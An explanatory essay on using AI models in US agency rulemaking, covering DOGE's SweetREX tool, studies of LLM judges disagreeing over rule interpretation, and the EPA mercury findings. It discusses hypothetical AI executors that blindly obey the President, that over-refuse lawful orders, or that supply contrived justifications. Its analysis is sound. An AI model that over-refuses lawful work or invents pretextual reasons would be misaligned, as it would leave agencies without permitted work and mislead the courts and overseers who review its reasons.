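The tool's "evidence-backed flags" would probably give HUD little protection in court, despite what DOGE promised in its slides. Judges would now interpret the statute for themselves, and they would give little *Skidmore* respect to a new reading that software produced along with a thousand others, because it would do badly on consistency and probably on thoroughness.

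James Goodwin and Arvind Salem raise a different worry in *FAR from the APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Companies train commercial models on huge amounts of online text, some of it prejudiced, which could influence a model in ways that nobody at the agency can detect. Federal agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which give them little power to demand information about training. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use slower, negotiated contracts for models that will help write rules.

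Their proposal would tell agencies more, though training data alone would not show why a model answered NO for one housing rule. Courts have a similar problem with human officials. They seldom ask what an official was really thinking and instead review the reasons and the record, so a hidden bias in Gemini might never come up in a lawsuit. SweetREX's stated criteria are easier to challenge, because under them reviewers weigh cost without checking whether the statute allows it.

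A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* describes only vaguely how Congress can delegate authority, and that it is "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgments about that. This may be too pessimistic about the technology, which has improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Lawyers also disagree about these judgments. A better model would presumably make fewer plain misreadings like those the HUD employee reported, but it still could not determine whether a statute requires 24 hours' notice or 48 when Congress wrote "reasonable".

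The official's criticism of DOGE's time estimates is stronger. According to the slides, the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent, partly by analysing more than 100,000 public comments very quickly. The official had worked on rules where reviewing comments often took weeks, even when the department was in a hurry.

### Five models and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether several models reach the same verdict when given the same rule and the same facts. For the rules, they adapted 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its chatbot Claude, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity". The models judged whether chatbot replies complied with these rules, using cases from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots.

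Five openly available models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama, each judged 1,000 conversations against all 56 rules. On 20 of the rules, their verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. On two of those, including the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", their verdicts were split in more than 85 percent.

To measure how badly the judges split, He and colleagues used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is

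*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose three of the five judges find that a reply complies and two find that it does not. Then *p* is 0.6, and *H* is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97. The value is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 at an even split. With five judges there are only three possibilities:

| Split | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
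| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

He and colleagues averaged this figure over all the conversations to get a score for each rule. If three conversations split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, the average is 0.56.

The headline results are less dramatic than they sound, because one dissenting model is enough to break unanimity. If each model independently departed from the usual answer in 13 percent of conversations, at least one of the five would dissent about half the time. So the models can fail to reach a consensus on a rule in most conversations even though each model is fairly consistent. Entropy also measures only agreement, so five models that make the same mistake score zero.

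### Telling the models how to read

He and colleagues then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and applied them to all 5,000 test conversations. Each model judged every conversation 13 times, once without guidance and once under each of 12 instructions about how to interpret the rule. They took these instructions from methods that lawyers use. "Narrow" resembles textualism, which stays close to the wording, and "Broad" resembles purposivism, which considers the rule's purpose. The other ten came from more specific maxims, such as reading each provision in light of the whole document.

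Giving the models a method generally made them agree more. Without one, disagreement was the highest or close to the highest for all five rules. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers picked the rules that had caused the most trouble, so the results do not show whether a method would help with rules on which the models already mostly agreed.

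They also checked which way the models lean without being given a method. For each model, they took the conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which of the two the model had reached without either instruction. All five models usually matched the broad verdict, but on a few rules most of them leaned towards the narrow one.

This matters for a tool like SweetREX. Suppose a model reviewing 1,000 sections of regulations finds that statutes require 700 of them when it is told to read the statutes broadly, but 300 when it is told to read them strictly (both figures are invented). Even if each instruction produced consistent answers from one run to the next, the outcome for 400 sections would depend on a sentence in the prompt. An estimate that statutes require about half of all federal regulations may reflect DOGE's instructions as much as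 the statutes.

The evidence is indirect because He and colleagues tested the models on short rules for chatbots, not on statutes, which come with definitions, cross-references and court decisions that can settle doubts. Much more capable models have appeared since. They may misunderstand fewer rules, but there is less reason to expect them to agree on what "humanity's benefit" consists of.

### Rewriting the rule

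Rewording a rule can also increase agreement, as when an agency turns a vague statute into a precise regulation. He and colleagues tried this with five rules, using a single model that judged each case under all 12 methods. Another model suggested new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. They also asked seven people whether the meaning had changed, and chose versions that most of them said had not changed substantially.

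The rewriting worked very well by the paper's measure. A rule requiring that replies "must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413, about what would result if one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 every time. After the model changed "minimize" to "prioritize actions that reduce" and made a few other edits, the average fell to 0.033.

Another rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised version said that replies must not "promote or condone" them, and the rule's entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The article's discussion describes this change in reverse.) The new wording is easier to apply, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe, for example, clearly does not promote torture, but it is debatable whether it opposes torture.

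The new rule is also weaker. The original seems to require a chatbot to object when a user praises slavery, while the new one lets it change the subject. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their method makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended. An agency that rewrote its regulations this way would be making policy, even if it only meant to remove confusion.

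### Should the models agree at all?

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement as a defect. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. On their view, when models disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85 percent of conversations, the disagreement is a sign that the rule leaves open a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. If all five models had agreed, that choice would still have existed but would have been harder to notice.

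They are right that agreement does not remove the choice. But the 85 percent is weak evidence of moral disagreement, because it counts conversations in which only one model dissented and probably includes many in which the rule hardly applied, as with the soup recipe.

People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time. A judge applying *Loper Bright*, for example, has to pick one best reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this but see three differences when a model does it. First, models are so cheap and convenient that one reading can spread very widely. Second, people tend to take a model's answer as final. Third, a court gives reasons under a judge's name, and a higher court can reverse its decision, while a model's answer usually comes with no such procedure.

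Their examples include real laws. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it screened its catalogue with ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book by hand. They point out that the Bible is a borderline case, which a yes-or-no answer hides. The Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant raises a similar problem without a language model. Taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and those who rely on the result may find out later that courts disagree.

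SweetREX had more procedure than either of these, since reviewers and lawyers could change every answer. But the model's legal conclusion came first, which gave it an advantage. The released guide and the slides contain no instruction for the model to report that a statute allows two readings, and the YES-or-NO column has no place for that answer.

### Trampolines and ordinary meaning

Some judges have started asking chatbots what words mean. Courts often give a legal text its "ordinary meaning", the sense an ordinary reader would take from it, and have traditionally relied on dictionaries and their own intuition to find it. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and other chatbots about "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. In a District of Columbia animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl used a chatbot to check a factual claim about common knowledge,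 asking whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the case for asking AI models what the words of a statute mean. Supporters argue that models learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing and so may capture how most people use a word. They add that a model could make judges more consistent and stop them from choosing whichever dictionary suits them. Critics reply that the answers are unreliable. For example, when models were asked whether something counted as "landscaping", different prompts produced both a yes and a no.

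Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that even a perfectly reliable model would not solve the problem, because asking for the ordinary meaning assumes there is only one. "Landscaping" can mean improving how a garden looks, maintaining its plants or reshaping the land. A judge would normally compare these senses and publish reasons for choosing one.

Their argument is a reason to ask a model for more than a yes, but it doesn't show that the models are useless. Suppose a model could report accurately that 60 percent of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 40 percent would not, the same split as three judges to two (an entropy of 0.97). That would be better evidence of usage than one judge's intuition, and it would show the disagreement that a bare yes hides. The court would still have to decide whether a 60 percent majority makes a meaning "ordinary", and what to do if it does not.

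Survey-like evidence helps only with interpretive questions. Nearly everyone might agree on what "an adequate margin of safety" means without knowing whether the fine-particle limit should be 8 or 9 micrograms per cubic meter.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a content-moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and, when the verdicts differ, sends the case back to the people who write the policy. An agency reviewing its regulations could similarly have an AI assess each section under both a broad and a strict instruction. In the invented example, the 400 sections whose answers changed would go to lawyers, and neither answer would be the default.

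That would show the lawyers where the choice of method matters, but it would miss some of the discretion. The model might answer YES under both instructions for the rule on notice to tenants, since Congress plainly ordered one, and then nobody would review the 24 hours.

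## Who supplies the choice when the official is a compliant AI

When Congress requires "reasonable" notice before an inspection and HUD picks 24 hours, the number comes from officials' sense of what tenants and landlords should put up with. A compliant AI executor has no such sense, so it would have to get the number from someone or something else. The choice of source can reverse the result, as when successive administrations applied the same Clean Air Act test for mercury from power plants in opposite ways.

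### "Appropriate and necessary"

Burning coal releases mercury, which builds up in fish and can harm the developing brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to study the dangers of power plants' toxic emissions, and to regulate those emissions if the Administrator then found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA has made that finding or its opposite six times.

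| Date | President | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Clinton | Yes | The EPA listed power plants for regulation |
| March 2005 | George W. Bush | No | The D.C. Circuit threw out the reversal in 2008, because the EPA had skipped the Act's procedure for taking an industry off the list |
| February 2012 | Obama | Yes, without considering cost | The EPA set limits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it had to consider cost |
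| April 2016 | Obama | Yes, after considering cost | The limits stayed in force |
| May 2020 | Trump | No | The limits stayed in force anyway |
| March 2023 | Biden | Yes | The finding still stands |

The five-Justice majority in *Michigan v. EPA*, the 2015 ruling on cost, did not say how the EPA should weigh cost, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that the agency has broad discretion over that. The majority also left open whether the EPA must count the benefits of reducing other pollutants, according to National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026).

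The answer can depend entirely on that last point. The EPA had estimated that its limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. The only benefits of cutting toxic pollutants that it could price came to between $4 million and $6 million a year. But equipment that removes toxic pollutants also removes ordinary fine particles, and the lives saved that way raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion. So there are at least three ways to do the sum:

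- Count only the priced benefits of cutting toxic pollutants. Costs are then at least 1,600 times the benefits, and the answer is no.
- Count every priced benefit. The limits then come out ahead by at least $27 billion a year, and the answer is yes.
- Count only toxic pollutants, but include the harms that nobody has managed to price. The answer then depends on whether preventing those harms is worth about $9.59 billion a year.

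In 2020 the EPA found that the costs of cutting toxic pollutants grossly outweighed the quantified benefits, as the American Public Power Association reported. In its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), the agency preferred something like the third method. It gave weight to harms without a dollar value and to the people most exposed, such as communities that live on locally caught fish. It also relied on a formal comparison of all costs and benefits, and found that the limits had probably cost much less than it had projected. It conceded that its preferred method was an exercise of judgment, in which "different decision-makers, can arrive at different conclusions under the same statutory provision."

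A compliant AI executor that took instructions from whoever ran the EPA would therefore have reached opposite findings under different leaders. An executor told only to follow the statute would have had to consider cost after 2015. But it could not have decided from the statute alone, because Congress never put a value on a child's lost ability to learn.

The EPA has since reversed itself over another provision, which tells it to review the limits every eight years and revise them "as necessary". In 2020 it found no revision necessary. In 2024 it cut the limit for particles that carry toxic metals by two thirds, and in February 2026 it repealed that change. All three times it accepted the finding that the 2012 limits protect health with an ample margin. Part of the later disagreement was factual, because the EPA now says it had too little data to show that plants burning lignite, a low-grade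 coal, could meet a stricter mercury limit. Its main objection to the metals limit was that it cost too much for the small risk that remained. The notice of the repeal, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), did not change the 2023 finding that regulating power plants is appropriate and necessary, so the EPA now accepts that finding but considers it unnecessary to go beyond the 2012 limits. Environmental groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit in March 2026.

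### A model of the President

A compliant AI could look to the President for the choice a statute leaves open. Rozenshtein, who warned of total enforcement, also describes how AI could act as the President's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would check their memos and decisions against it. White House staff would periodically show the President a sample of the model's decisions and correct any drift. The President could then have an "opinion" on matters he had never thought about, such as guidance on labelling organic food.

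Rozenshtein means this as a warning to supporters of the unitary executive, the theory that all executive power belongs to the President. But there is a serious argument for presidential control. The President and Vice President are the only officials the whole country elects. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, then a law professor who had worked in the Clinton White House, argued that a President who openly directs agencies makes them more effective and more accountable, because voters can see who is responsible. On this view, the mercury finding could properly change with the presidency.

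It is less clear whether a model could know what the President wants. Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, pressed Rozenshtein on this, and Rozenshtein agreed that President Trump's preferences are unstable and that on some matters he may not have any. But he answered that the model needs only to predict what the President wants better than today's officials do. He expects the model to matter most for obscure decisions, where few political appointees are trying to please the President. The President has also said least about those decisions, so the model would have the least to learn from.

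A model trained on President Trump's statements would presumably tend to decide against limits on coal plants, since in April 2025 he signed an order on reviving the coal industry. But his support for coal is not enough to determine how much he would pay to prevent brain damage in children. The model would have to make up a figure, and the agency would attribute it to the President. Kagan's argument depends on the President having made the decision. If he has not, he can disown the result, and voters are no better off than if an unknown official had chosen.

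### Whom the statute names

In his reply to Kagan, *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006), Stack argued that Congress names the President when it wants the President to decide, and often names an agency head instead. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers toxic pollutants, assigns the mercury finding to "the Administrator" but lets the President exempt a plant from a limit for up to two years if the technology to meet it is unavailable and national security calls for the exemption. President Trump used that power for a list of plants in April 2025. If the President could already make any decision that the Act gives the Administrator, Congress would have had less reason to name him here.

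Presidents direct agencies anyway. The 2024 limits and the 2026 repeal both followed executive orders that directed the EPA to review earlier rules. In February 2025 President Trump ordered that his and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law bind every employee of the executive branch. The order cannot bind judges, but a compliant AI would have to use the President's or Attorney General's reading of a statute until a court ruled. The order can also settle policy indirectly. If the Attorney General concluded that "appropriate" excludes the benefits of removing fine particles, the opinion could reverse a decision that regulating mercury is appropriate.

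The Supreme Court strengthened the President's position again on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it voted six to three to strike down the law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts held that all power delegated to the executive branch is the President's, so the President must be able to remove at will the officers who use it. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

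*Slaughter* concerns who may fire an official, not who makes the official's decision. A President who wants a new mercury finding may still need an Administrator willing to sign it. An Administrator who refuses can be fired, and the public then learns that something was wrong. If the builders of an AI executor made it obey the President directly, he could change the finding without firing anyone, and the public would have no such signal.

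Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that the President would control them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. He suggested that courts might need to reconsider whether those grants satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. His question applies with more force to an AI that immediately carries out every presidential instruction, because Congress expected slower and less obedient officials when it wrote most of these statutes.

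### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

Goldsmith raised the objection to Rozenshtein's warning that the danger is hard to see if voters elect the President and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein answered that the constraint was "doing a lot of work", since nobody is sure how to build it.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of legal requirements and to refuse instructions that would break them. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter explain that a civil servant has reasons to refuse an unlawful order. She has legal protection if she refuses, she may face prosecution under a later President if she complies, and she has a conscience. But they expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

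A law-following system would have helped with some of the mercury decisions. In 2005 it should have refused to take power plants off the list without the required procedure. The 2012 decision would have been harder. The EPA believed it could wait to consider cost until it set the limits, the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2014, and four dissenting Justices sided with the EPA in 2015. A careful system could easily have reached the same wrong conclusion. Its designers would have had to decide how sure it must be that an order is unlawful before it refuses. A system that refused whenever it estimated a one-in-ten chance of illegality would block much of what agencies do, including rules that courts would uphold.

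After 2015, a law-following AI would have refused to make any finding that ignored cost. But the EPA considered cost in both 2016 and 2020, and no court decided between the two findings, so the AI would have carried out an order to make either one.

Someone also has to interpret the law. If the executor follows the February 2025 order, it takes its interpretation from the President and the Attorney General, who may also have issued the instruction it is supposed to check. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes binding legal opinions for the executive branch, to prevent biased opinions that approve harmful uses of AI. They also ask whether designers could make government systems comply automatically with court orders. That would be a firmer check, but only on questions that a court has already decided.

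### Sending open choices to a person

The AI could instead do the research and the arithmetic, and stop to ask whenever the law allows more than one answer. For the mercury finding, it might ask the Administrator whether to count the benefits of removing fine particles and how much weight to give harms without a price. The rest of the finding would follow from the evidence and her answers. The official Congress named in the statute would then make these choices, and Congress could question her about them.

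Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that existing law would generally let federal agencies use machine learning even to make rules and decide cases, as long as officials use it with care. On the nondelegation doctrine, they pointed out that a learning algorithm needs a goal in mathematical form, so somebody must have stated the goal more exactly than the intelligible-principle test requires, and that the machine resembles a measuring instrument officials have chosen to use.

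That argument suited the systems of 2017 better than it suits language models. A programmer who wanted an algorithm to find dangerous power plants first had to define "dangerous" in numbers. An official can now give a language model the words "appropriate and necessary" and receive a finding, even though nobody has decided how to value the unpriced harms. Coglianese and Lehr's safeguard would apply only if the agency required someone to write those values down.

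The Constitution may also impose limits. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, raises two questions he considers novel. The first is whether a President could defer to a model so heavily that he abdicates his responsibilities. The Office of Legal Counsel has concluded, for example, that only the President can decide whether to approve a bill. The second is whether AI agents that replaced Cabinet members in practice would count as "Officers of the United States", who must be appointed by methods the Constitution prescribes. Until courts answer these questions, an agency is safer if a properly appointed person makes the decision.

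The main objection is that this person may sign off without making the choice. Courts require little more than a signature, at least when a private company does the work, since the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's approval of USAC's figures regardless of how readily the FCC gave it. It was also easier for the SweetREX reviewers to agree with the model than to disagree. And the executor can refer a choice only if it recognises that the law leaves one open, so it would not ask whether to count fine particles if it thought the law already settled the question.

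The volume of cases is another difficulty. Rozenshtein guesses that about 99 percent of the executive branch's work, by volume, is deciding individual cases. Suppose an AI handled 400,000 disability claims a year and found an open choice in one of every ten (both figures are invented). If officials spent an hour on each choice, the agency would need about 20 of them working full time. They would probably differ in generosity, as disability judges do now, unless the agency settled each recurring question once by rule, as it did with the grid. A rule would not help with questions that never recur in the same form.

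### Narrower statutes

Congress could also make the choice itself. It did so for most other industries in the same section of the Clean Air Act, after the EPA had made little progress on toxic pollutants. A plant counts as a major source if it can emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. For most kinds of existing plant, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 percent. An executor with good emissions data could calculate that minimum without any view on the value of health. It would need such a view only to decide whether to set a stricter limit, because the Act tells the EPA to consider cost at that stage.

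Such a rule would not change with the presidency, and voters could blame the legislators who wrote it. But a majority has to agree on it, and sometimes a majority may accept only an open phrase. In 1990 Congress could have applied the 12 percent rule to power plants too, but it chose to wait for a study before deciding, partly because other parts of the same law would already reduce their pollution.

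Taking power back later is harder. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress might need a veto-proof majority, since a President is unlikely to sign away his own authority. The Congressional Research Service describes easier options for agencies run by commissions. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs at least one member from the minority party. Under the supermajority rule, an AI executor working for the commission would have to wait for that member's consent, so nobody could supply the missing value alone.

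### Giving reasons for an order

The agency has to explain the choice, whoever supplies it, or the decision will fail arbitrary-and-capricious review. If the official is a compliant AI, the true explanation may be that its superior told it what to conclude.

An agency may lawfully reopen a question because of an order. The D.C. Circuit has called a change of administration a "perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits, and the EPA relied on that ruling in 2026. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency that changes its policy must admit the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because the agency's reasons must come from factors the statute allows.

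An agency may not invent its reasons for a decision. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary decided to add a citizenship question to the national census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that officials may have political motives as well as their stated reasons, but sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived.

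An honest executor could therefore obey some instructions more easily than others. If the Administrator told it to give little weight to benefits that nobody can price, it could record that as the reason, and a judge could decide whether the Act permits it. If she told it to find that mercury does not harm children, it could give no honest reason, because the evidence is against that finding. An instruction to repeal a rule and then find a justification would be awkward. A human official might persuade herself that the justification had convinced her all along, whereas the executor's logs could show that the order came first. It is unclear whether challengers would get to see those logs, and DiNapoli notes that a President's exchanges with a model could raise claims of executive privilege.

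The litigation over the 2026 repeal may show how much explanation a court will demand. The EPA estimated that the repeal would save $670 million over ten years, but put no dollar value on the health benefits that would be lost. The National Law Review article suggests that, if the EPA already has tools for estimating those benefits, the judges may ask why it did not use them. An executor that had left out the estimates on instruction could not justify the omission by saying that the Administrator had ordered it. It would need her reason, and she might not have given one.
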